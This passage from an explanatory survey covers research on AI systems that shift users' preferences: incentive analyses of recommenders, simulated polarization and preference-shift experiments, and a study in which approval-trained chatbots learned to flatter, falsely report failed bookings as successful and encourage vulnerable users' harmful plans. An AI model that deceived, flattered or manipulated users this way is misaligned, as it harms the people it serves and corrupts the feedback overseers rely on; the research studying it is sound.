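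1. A model predicts the total watch time of a session after each candidate video.
2. The recommender shows the video with the highest prediction.
3. Viewers respond, and the company records how long their sessions last.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the new sessions and repeat.

A video early in the session may lead the viewer toward something more absorbing, and the recorded total includes whatever the recommender shows afterwards. Each round of retraining therefore measures how well the current policy does over a session, and the choices made after retraining improve on that policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the best policy for the whole session, even though the recommender chooses only the next video. The recommender's effective horizon is the length of the longest outcome it predicts.

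The convergence result leaves out much of how real recommenders work. Viewers and videos change while the model is learning, and companies filter and reorder the recommendations before anyone sees them. But a developer can't rule out long-term influence just because the system picks one item at a time.

### Cutting the path through the user's opinions

Another approach leaves the horizon unchanged and changes what the system earns reward for. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this approach with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for the system's decision, nodes for facts about the world, and a node for the utility the system maximizes. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop.

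The running example is a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has a reason to use the decision to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't control it.

They call this a control incentive. An older definition asked only whether an agent would benefit from controlling something, and so implied that a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it can't. The new one asks what the agent can affect through its actual decision. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the total utility, and let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the utility if the variable $X$ behaved as though the decision had been $d$, with everything else responding to the real decision. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,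 some situation $c$ that can arise and some alternative decision $d$ give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid c]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}\mid c].$$

For the lecturer, this compares the expected test results with what they would be if the lecture stayed in person but attendance were what it would be online.

Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Checking for such a path requires no numbers. If there is no path, there is no control incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is one, some numbers would produce an incentive, but the real ones may not.

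They apply the test to an algorithm that selects posts for a social media feed to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. This completes a path from posts to clicks through the user's opinions, so the algorithm may have a control incentive on those opinions. For example, a more emotional user might be easier to predict, which would make it easier to get clicks from them.

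Developers can't stop posts from affecting a user's opinions, but they can stop those changes in opinion from affecting the algorithm's reward. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. If a month of posts makes the user angry and the angry user clicks more, the extra clicks don't increase the reward.

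This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. A model trained on people partway through a month of angry posts would include that effect. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats the response to each post as independent of the others, or one trained on users who have each seen only one post. They also warn that if a proxy for the user's opinions, something that changes along with them, raises the score, an algorithm can still shift those opinions while pursuing the proxy.

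Stopping updates to the predictor is therefore not enough. The reward model that Meta trained on hearts estimated the chance of a heart from the conversation so far. If such a model has learned that users are easy to please after enjoying twenty turns of praise, it will predict more hearts for those users even if its developers never train it again. A system that maximized these predictions over whole conversations could gain by getting users into that state. To remove this incentive, developers have to keep asking how the user would have responded at the start.

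### The reluctant poet

In a DR-MDP, always asking the original user means maximizing initial reward:

$$U_{\text{IR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing, which is the answer most people would want. Natural Bob rates every conspiracy video −100, however much influenced Bob would enjoy it.

Initial reward does worse with Derek, whose story Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate life as a poet. Initial reward counts only what Derek wanted at the start, so it excludes the −10 that he gives each step once he is a poet. The best policy is therefore to make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever.

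The policy changes Derek's preferences, although the objective doesn't reward this. He wanted the life of a poet, and that life happens to change what he wants. In a causal influence diagram, his changed preferences would have no arrow to the utility, so there would be no control incentive on them. There is still an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because every optimal policy changes him. They chose the broader definition to cover side effects like this one.

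The narrower definition covers influence that helps the system earn reward, while the broader one also covers influence that the user may need protection from. If Bob became immune to conspiracy theories, a system maximizing real-time reward would stop showing them to him, because they would earn −100 every time. If Derek became immune to misery, a system maximizing initial reward would still push him into poetry.

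Maximizing initial reward can also trap people in preferences they would otherwise outgrow. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one and bring him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when the chatbot first learns what he values. The chatbot encourages these ways of thinking, even if Charlie would have questioned them himself. Asking him again every few months what he values might not help, because by then he may sincerely repeat what the chatbot has been encouraging.

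Freezing the user's evaluations also leads the system to recommend clickbait again. The trusting reader rates clickbait 3 and a good article 2. If the system always uses those ratings, it chooses clickbait at every step, even after the real reader has stopped trusting the system. So a developer who freezes evaluations to prevent manipulation also loses the complaints that would have revealed some of it.

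### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which resemble something researchers already use or have proposed. They find that each one either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

| Objective | What it optimizes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The score each step gets from the user as they are at that step | Influence: converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
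| Final reward | The score every step gets from the user as they are at the end | Influence: converts Bob even if the horizon is one step |
| Initial reward | The score every step gets from the user as they were at the start | Influence: makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The score each step gets from the user as they would have been by then if the system had done nothing | Influence: still makes Derek a poet, and can't aim to improve on how the user would have developed alone |
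| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the user's natural development unchanged | Caution: does nothing for Bob, Derek or Diana |
| Myopic reward | The current user's score for the next step only | Influence: serves clickbait and makes Derek a poet |
| Privileged reward | The score every step gets from one cognitive state that the designer has chosen as correct | Influence: depends on the choice, and converts Bob if the designer chooses influenced Bob |
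| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible version of the user finds at least as good as inaction | Caution: does nothing for Bob, Derek or Diana |

The final reward objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because earlier evaluations don't count. Under this objective, the system should show Bob a single conspiracy video, because he would rate it 100 after watching it, whereas if left alone he would rate inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on raters' comparisons resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. The resemblance is loose because the raters are usually not the users, so the incentive is to influence raters, and because a reward model combines the judgments of many people in many moods.

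They designed ParetoUD to permit influence that is clearly good. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total that a user in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to a policy. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

for every cognitive state that any policy could produce. "Pareto" adds that no other unambiguously desirable policy may be better for one version of the user without being worse for another.

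This objective works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that remaining undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. With Diana, the system has to do nothing, because the tired version of Diana objects to nudges.

The requirement of unanimity also gives a veto to every version of the user that the system could create, including versions that would exist only if the system manipulated the user. Suppose that, without the system's influence, Bob would welcome help with his taxes, but the system could turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would refuse the help as a government trick. The requirement would then prevent the system from helping Bob, even if he never became a conspiracy theorist.

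ParetoUD wouldn't distinguish Marta from Tom either. Marta used to find opera pompous, so her earlier self might well veto the arias, just as Tom's earlier self would veto the quarrels. The test that seemed most useful for telling them apart is based on how the change came about. Another is based on meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, but a DR-MDP has no explicit way to represent these, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

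False beliefs look easier to deal with than changed desires. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an objective could score each step as the user would if their beliefs were correct. Alice's assistant would then gain nothing by leaving out her bad readings, because she would give it a low score if she knew about them. Developers would need a source of truth, which they often have for medical readings. To do the same for Tom, they would have to decide what he ought to want, which is the difficulty with privileged reward.

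The comparison shows that eight particular objectives go wrong in small invented examples, but it doesn't prove that a good objective is impossible. The cases of Bob and Diana pose a more general problem, because anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but not convert Bob needs an objective that uses more than their payoffs.

### Whether a trained system would act on the incentive

All these results describe policies that maximize an objective, but training may never find such policies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists too little data or training, limited capacity, and local optima as reasons. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would score higher.

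Suppose a system has learned to leave Bob alone and then tries showing him a single conspiracy video. Natural Bob gives the video −100, and if the system then goes back to doing nothing, influenced Bob gives that −100 as well. The system earns −200 over two steps, when leaving Bob alone would have earned 20. A temporary run of two or three videos also earns less than leaving him alone, and a run must last at least four videos to earn more. A system that learned by making small changes could therefore stay with the harmless policy forever.

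Longer plans are harder to find by chance. If influence is rewarded only after twenty particular actions in a row, a system that starts by choosing at random between two actions at each step will get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. This is a reason to doubt that recommenders discover elaborate schemes, but partial influence may bring partial rewards, which would let the system learn a plan one step at a time. Language models also don't start from random behavior. As *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out, they learn from human text that already contains manipulation, so training on approval may only have to make an existing behavior more common.

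A system has an incentive to influence people only if the reward it gains from changing them exceeds the reward it gives up to do so, and a system whose outputs barely affect anyone may have no such incentive. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real video service and its viewers.

Better evidence would come from training two systems that differ only in their objective. One could be rewarded for users' reactions as they occur, and the other for the reactions a model predicts from users' original preferences. If the first system changed users more than the second, relative to the same baseline, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the systems' data or design.

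Researchers could also vary the horizon. With Bob's payoffs, a system that acts on the incentive should leave him alone at a horizon of two steps and convert him at three. If it converts him at both horizons, something other than the calculated incentive is responsible. If it leaves him alone at both, it may not have found the better policy for three steps, and might find it with more training.

In a third test, researchers could fix the users' preferences so that influence no longer changes them, then train the system further and see whether it adapts, as earlier with Tom's quarrels. The system should give up influence that was useful only because it changed people, and keep influence that was a side effect of something else. This would distinguish Bob's case from Derek's.

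Researchers can run all of these tests without human subjects by writing rules for how simulated users change. They can then simulate the same user over the same year twice, once with the system and once without it, which is impossible with a human user like Tom.

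## Measuring preference shift in simulated recommender systems

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used simulated users to test a method that a company could apply before releasing a new recommender. The method estimates how the recommender would change its users' preferences, compares the result with a baseline, and penalizes the difference during training. It worked in their simulation, though they had designed the users so that the recommender would have an incentive to manipulate them.

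### Inferring preferences from choices

A company can see what its users choose, but not what they want. The method represents each item as a list of numbers, or vector, $x$, in which each number measures some feature of the item. A user's preferences form a matching vector $u$, in which each number measures how much the user likes that feature. The value the user gets from an item, which Carroll and colleagues call engagement, is

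$$\hat r(u,x)=u^\top x=u_1x_1+u_2x_2+\dots$$

Suppose videos have only two features, music and quarreling, so that a choir clip is $(1,0)$ and a quarrel clip is $(0,1)$. If Tom's preferences are $(0.8,0.6)$, he gets a value of 0.8 from the choir clip and 0.6 from the quarrel clip.

At each step, the recommender shows a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. People don't always pick what they like best, so the model gives each item a probability:

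$$P(x\mid s,u)\propto P_s(x)\,e^{\beta u^\top x}.$$

Here $P_s(x)$ is the item's share of the slate $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks what they like. If half the slate is music and half is quarrels, Tom picks music 55% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 69% when it is 4.

The researchers assume this choice rule and use data to learn how preferences change.

1. A neural network receives the slates that a past user saw and the choices they made up to some point.
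2. It outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step.
3. The choice rule converts that distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate.
4. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices that users actually made.

The network never receives anyone's true preferences. It has to find preferences that would explain the choices.

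To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use the network to estimate a user's preferences, have the new recommender produce a slate, and draw a choice at random from the predicted probabilities. They add that choice to the user's history and repeat. Averaging many of these simulated futures shows how preferences are likely to shift. The forecast is less reliable if the new recommender produces histories unlike any in the data.

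The old recommender may also have already changed existing users' preferences, and a forecast that starts today would include that change in its baseline. The researchers therefore train two more networks. One estimates what a user wanted at the start from their later choices, and the other simulates how the user's history would have gone with a different recommender.

Researchers have to assume a choice rule because the data can't establish one. Someone who clicks on music slightly more often than on quarrels may like the two almost equally, or may much prefer music and click carelessly. Researchers could avoid the assumption by predicting only clicks, but they would then have no estimate of preferences to compare with a baseline.

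### A distance between two histories

Let $u_t^\pi$ be the user's preferences at step $t$ with recommender $\pi$, and $x_t^\pi$ the item they pick. Let $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ be their preferences in a baseline case that the researchers are willing to treat as safe. The distance between the two histories is

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi-(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

This is how much more the user likes the items they picked than they would have liked the same items with the baseline preferences.

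Suppose Tom watches three quarrels in a row while his preferences move from $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$ and then to $(0,1)$. With a random feed, his preferences would have stayed at $(0.8,0.6)$ for the first two steps and reached $(0.6,0.8)$ at the third.

| Step | Tom's preferences | Value of the quarrel to Tom | Value with his initial preferences | Value with his random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
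| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The distance is 0.6 from his initial preferences and 0.4 from his random-feed preferences.

$D$ can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If Tom's third clip had been of a choir, he would have got 0 from it, whereas with his initial preferences he would have got 0.8. That step would add −0.8 to the distance from his initial preferences instead of 0.4, even though his preferences had moved just as far.

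The measure $D$ detects a shift in preferences only when the shift changes how much the user likes the items they pick. This suits a search for manipulation that benefits the recommender, since it gains from changing Tom's preferences only if he then likes what it shows him. But if Tom's love of music turned into a love of fast cars while he watched only quarrels, $D$ could be zero.

### The two baselines

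The simplest baseline is what the user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues call it "very crude", because it counts every change against the recommender, including changes that would have happened anyway. A recommender that minimized the distance from this baseline would act to keep users' preferences from changing.

Their other baseline is meant to allow for natural change. Ideally, it would be the preferences someone would develop if they could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks slates at random. The later model with Bob and Derek instead measures influence against a system that does nothing.

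But a random feed still influences people, and its influence depends on what is in the catalog. If most uploads were quarrels, a random feed would be mostly quarrels, and Tom's supposedly natural preferences would drift toward them. Real users would probably also give up on a random feed quickly. And without this service, Tom may have spent more time at choir practice instead of using another feed.

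Carroll and colleagues treat changes close to these baselines as probably safe and flag the rest for a closer look. They accept that this will flag some harmless changes, like Marta's. They do not claim that the baselines show which changes are good.

### Users who are easier to satisfy in one place

To check the method, the researchers needed to know users' true preferences, so they simulated users with rules they wrote themselves. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, given as an angle. In a talk about the paper, Carroll and colleagues illustrate such preferences with a range from sensationalized news to dry journalism. All the users start with preferences near 130°.

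These users move toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. A feed full of one kind of content therefore gradually makes them want that content. The result resembles the adaptive preferences that worried Elster.

The researchers then gave the recommender an incentive to exploit this by making $\beta$ depend on the user's preferences, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users at 270° pick what they like much more reliably, so they are easier to satisfy. With an evenly mixed feed, the choice rule implies an average engagement of about 0.45 per step at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. Users with a random feed tend to drift to the nearer peak at 80°. Moving them to 270° turns their preferences by 140°, so they end up liking things they would have disliked at the start.

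The researchers simulated 10,000 histories of 10 steps each to train the network, keeping 2,500 of them to check its predictions. The network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as exact calculations that used the true rules. It also predicted well what would happen with the random recommender, which had not produced any of the data, although half the histories came from a fairly similar recommender.

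Carroll and colleagues then trained myopic recommenders, which optimize only for the next step, and long-horizon ones, which use reinforcement learning to account for later steps. To speed up training, they gave the recommenders running estimates of each user's current preferences, initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have under a random feed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a recommender that saw only clicks would discover the same strategies.

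Some of the recommenders maximized engagement alone. For the others, the researchers subtracted a penalty for each of the two distances. Because engagement is part of both distances, the penalized objective simplifies to a weighted sum of three scores for the items that users picked, one based on their current preferences, one on their initial preferences and one on their random-feed preferences. These are the real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward from the eight objectives compared earlier, and the researchers weighted them equally.

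The table gives average totals, calculated with the users' true rules. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

| Items scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
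| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one and drove users' preferences into a single region of the circle. The items those users picked had no net value when judged by their initial preferences, and negative value when judged by their random-feed preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

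The penalized long-horizon recommender has by far the highest sum, but the researchers trained it to maximize that sum. The result therefore shows that the training succeeded, but doesn't show that users were better off. The paper describes the recommender's engagement as "slightly lower", but 5.28 is 30% below what the unpenalized version achieved, and even below the ordinary myopic recommender. A drop of that size would probably matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

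The penalty may also have overcorrected. Users of the penalized long-horizon recommender would have got 6.21 from the items they picked if they had kept their initial preferences, but got 5.28 with the preferences they actually had. Their distance from the initial baseline is therefore −0.93. To some extent, the recommender was serving its users' initial preferences rather than their current ones. Initial reward had the same fault in the clickbait example.

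### When researchers have to estimate the users

A real company wouldn't have the true rules, so it would have to train its recommender on the learned user model and use the same model to judge the results. Carroll and colleagues tried this with the long-horizon recommenders and compared the model's scores with the true ones.

| Items scored by | Unpenalized: true | Unpenalized: estimated | Penalized: true | Penalized: estimated |
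|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Random-feed preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model gave the unpenalized recommender more than twice its true score. It predicted users' engagement almost exactly, and most of the error comes from the random-feed row, where it was wrong about what users would have wanted with a random feed. Logs of real behavior can't directly correct that error, because each user lives through only one history. Here the error also made the more manipulative recommender look better than it was.

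The model still ranked the penalized recommender far above the unpenalized one, so a company could have used it to choose between them. It was less reliable for close comparisons. A penalized recommender trained on the true users had a higher actual score than one trained on the learned model, 16.05 to 15.52, but the model estimated their scores at 14.87 and 15.15, reversing the order.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting will be like that. They also acknowledge that they assumed the form of the choice rule. In one test they gave the network the wrong values of $\beta$, and its estimates stayed fairly accurate until the errors in $\beta$ became large. But the rule in that test still had the right form, and nobody knows whether real users follow a rule of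 that form.

The simulated users are simple in other ways too. They must pick something from every slate, so they can't close the app. Their tastes change only because of what they expect the feed to contain, whereas real people's tastes also depend on what they believe about the world. The model defines a "preference" as whatever explains the next choice, so it can't represent Tom's wish to spend less time on his phone.

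### Polarizing users to get more clicks

Another simulation tested whether a learning algorithm would discover a harmful strategy by itself. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering as manipulating users' opinions as part of a recommender's policy to maximize long-term engagement. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it would make a different recommendation in at least one situation had it learned in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. This resembles the earlier proposal to hold users' preferences fixed and see whether the system gives up its influence.

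Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender shows a user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user's chance of clicking on a post depends on its source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%. They based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

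The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much total reward will follow from each action in each situation. Commercial systems tend to use neural networks for this, but the researchers used a simpler version that provably converges on the best policy, because a neural network might have stopped at a harmless local optimum. Their experiment therefore tests whether tampering increases reward in this environment, but not how readily a commercial system would learn to do it.

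For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases.

- In roughly the first quarter, it mostly tried centrist and left-wing posts to find out what kind of user it had.
- In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked.
- In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often.

The policy did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. Centrists work as a control because recommendations in this simulation can't polarize them, and the policy showed them what they already liked.

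A rough calculation shows why the second phase is worthwhile for the recommender. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the strong left user at the starting rate of 40%. If the recommender uses eight of those posts for the right-wing source instead, it can expect 0.8 clicks from them, so it needs more than 11.2 from the other 22 to increase the total. That happens if the user's click rate on left-wing posts rises above about 51%.

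A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the harmful policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. That is a fair concern about algorithms that search for the maximum reward, but the crude policy also tampers with the user, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side and polarize the user by accident. A recommender trained on users whose preferences can't change would be a better comparison.

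Recommendations could also affect users only by polarizing them, so the algorithm could not discover a benign kind of influence. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation shows that a recommender *can* exploit user tampering, but is weaker evidence of what would happen on a real platform. For his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) instead studied deliberate manipulation by rewarding simulated recommenders for polarizing or depolarizing their users.

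Users in these simulations don't resist influence, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their own preferences. That could make them harder for a recommender to influence, but only if they notice that something is trying to change them.

### From a penalty to a budget

The 2022 penalty lowers a recommender's score for influencing users, but the recommender may still influence them if the gain exceeds the penalty. In Bob's case, the penalty is larger. Under the three-part objective, leaving Bob alone earns 10 from each part, or 30 per step. Once the system has converted him, a conspiracy video earns 100 from influenced Bob, −100 from his initial preferences and −100 from the preferences he would have had if left alone, for a total of −100. So the system leaves him alone however far ahead it plans.

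But if influenced Bob were even more enthusiastic and rated the videos 300, each video after the first would earn 100 in total, and the system would convert him at any horizon of six steps or more.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a fixed limit instead. They compare a person's expected preferences $\theta_t$ under a policy $\pi$ with those under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

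$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

The designer chooses the distance $d$. A policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\leq B\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta_\theta(t)\leq\delta_{\max}\text{ for every }t.$$

$B$ limits cumulative influence, and no amount of engagement can raise that limit. With ordinary geometric distance and the random feed as the reference, the distances for Tom's three steps are 0, 0.28 and 0.63, which total 0.91. Setting $B$ to 1 would allow that total, but a $\delta_{\max}$ of 0.5 would rule out the third step. Unlike the 2022 measure, this distance is never negative, and it would detect Tom's new love of fast cars whatever he was watching.

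Under these formulas, a shift of 0.1 that happens in the first week of a year and persists uses 5.2 of the budget, while the same shift in the last week uses only 0.1. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a system could open the whole permitted gap in a single step. To limit speed, they would need to cap how much the gap can grow per step.

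Averaging can also hide influence. A recommender that made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, could leave the average user's views unchanged. Designers would have to calculate the budget separately for each person, and even then, opposite shifts in two possible futures for the same person could cancel out.

Kanwal and Tran also leave open the size of the budget, the choice of distance and the reference policy. They have not tested the proposal in an experiment. They suggest that the right reference depends on the setting. For example, an AI tutor's influence might be compared with a human tutor's. They accept that comparing with no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, because the system may need to change those preferences to help.

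A budget alone would treat Marta's opera and Tom's quarrels the same if their preferences had shifted by the same amount, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints. One requires that people still endorse how things went when they look back at the end. Tom would pass that test, so the budget would have to protect him.

Another constraint rules out systems that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. The model can express this constraint because it represents beliefs separately from preferences. The constraint would count against Alice's assistant for convincing her that she is healthy, even if doing so barely changed what she wants.

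### What real interaction logs can check

No one seems to have published a test of the 2022 method on logs from real users, though researchers have used such logs to study related questions. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) trained a recommender on about a million real movie ratings from 6,040 people, then let it recommend movies to simulated users. Some simulated users had no systematic preferences, so any trend in the popularity of what they watched had to come from the recommender. But the researchers still invented the rules for how the simulated users behaved.

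Other work looks for changes in real people's tastes. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) compared users' first 15 ratings on a movie recommendation site with their last 15 and found that their preferences among broad groups of movies stayed "relatively fixed". *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) reports that its model could follow shifts in the categories of books people interacted with.

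The two findings don't conflict, since tastes can be stable in one setting and change in another. But neither measures an induced preference shift, because neither compares what people wanted with what they would have wanted under a different recommender. A reader may switch from novels to history because of the recommendations, or because she has started a history degree.

A company with logs from several recommenders could train the user model on data from some of them, predict what users would choose with another, and check the predictions against that recommender's log. Carroll and colleagues suggest that predicting behavior successfully would give some confidence in the method.

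Their own results show how much such a test could miss. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated engagement was off by only 0.09, while the estimate based on random-feed preferences was off by 3.31. A company that checked only the engagement forecast would have judged the model excellent. To check the random-feed estimate, the company would have to give some real users a random feed, and it would still see only their choices.

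## Language models trained on user approval

A language model can write whatever its user would most like to read, whereas a recommender chooses among items that other people have made. Since 2024, several teams have trained language models on approval and examined what the models learned. Most teams used other language models to supply the approval, because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on the reactions of real people in distress would be expensive and hard to justify.

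### From a thumbs-up to a new model

A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, so developers can't use it directly in the usual training method, which requires comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. It makes replies like the good ones more likely and those like the bad ones less likely.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used KTO for the main experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps.

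1. The chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users, 160 for each environment.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and drop the rest.
4. They train the chatbot on those labels, and the new version begins the next round.

The score in step 2 is an average over the ratings the simulated user might have given. If $p(k)$ is the probability that the rating model assigns to rating $k$, the score is

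$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k).$$

A reply with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 has an expected score of 7.4, slightly higher than that of a reply certain to get a 7.

Such small differences matter because training always selects the top sixteenth of replies. If all 160 replies warn a gambler to stop, the ten gentlest warnings may get the thumbs-up, and the next version will warn even more gently. A chatbot can therefore become more indulgent gradually, gaining a little reward each time, whereas Bob's system had to lose reward first. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, since the model's safety training discouraged them.

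### What the chatbot learned in each setting

In the booking setting, a user asks for help with a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. One user wants *Hamilton* tickets as a surprise for their parents' anniversary. The chatbot tries to book, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. With training, the chatbot learned to hide the error by claiming that the booking had succeeded, questioning whether the trip was a good idea, or carrying on as if it had never tried to book.

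Of the behaviors in these experiments, the false report of success comes closest to the experience machine. The user still wants the tickets, doesn't have them, and is satisfied only because of a false belief. But the experience machine would also simulate the evening at the theater, whereas this user will find out the truth at the door. The model gets a good rating for the lie only because the user gives the rating before finding out. A hedonist can therefore condemn the lie as easily as Nozick can.

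Questioning the trip instead changes what the user wants. A user who decides that New York would be miserable in this weather no longer wants the tickets that the chatbot failed to get. This resembles the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, except that the chatbot prompted the user's change of mind.

In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence, and the chatbot sees notes about their history. These users rate it highly if it supports what they already want to do. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, is thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more, and asks to be told that it's okay. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and advises her to keep an eye on the inventory. Most of the satisfaction here comes from flattery, but the chatbot also encourages a false belief by telling her that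 she is only borrowing.

In the advice setting, users are undecided about whether to do something. One wonders, for example, whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation adds the outcome to the conversation. Users who go ahead have a good time and rate the chatbot's next reply more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and satisfaction rose because more users went ahead. Alice's assistant influenced her in the same way when it mentioned only her good readings.

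In the political setting, the chatbot inferred users' opinions from how they phrased their questions. It already agreed with users fairly often before training, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. This flattery raises the rating without changing what the user believes or wants.

Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. In their settings, the chatbot mostly exploits what the simulated users already reward. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about false beliefs and flattery, but little about whether a chatbot would give people new desires that are easier to satisfy.

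The study also leaves the theory about long horizons largely untested, because its conversations had only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful. That probably reflects the limits of their method rather than the absence of an incentive.

### Singling out the users who can be misled

Most people who ask a therapist about their gambling don't want encouragement to gamble more, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only some users rewarded encouragement, and the notes on those users described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

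Some invented ratings show why a small minority is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate a warning 7 and encouragement 2, while vulnerable users rate a warning 4 and encouragement 9. If a share $v$ of users is vulnerable, the average ratings are

$$\text{warn everyone: } 7-3v,\qquad \text{encourage everyone: } 2+7v.$$

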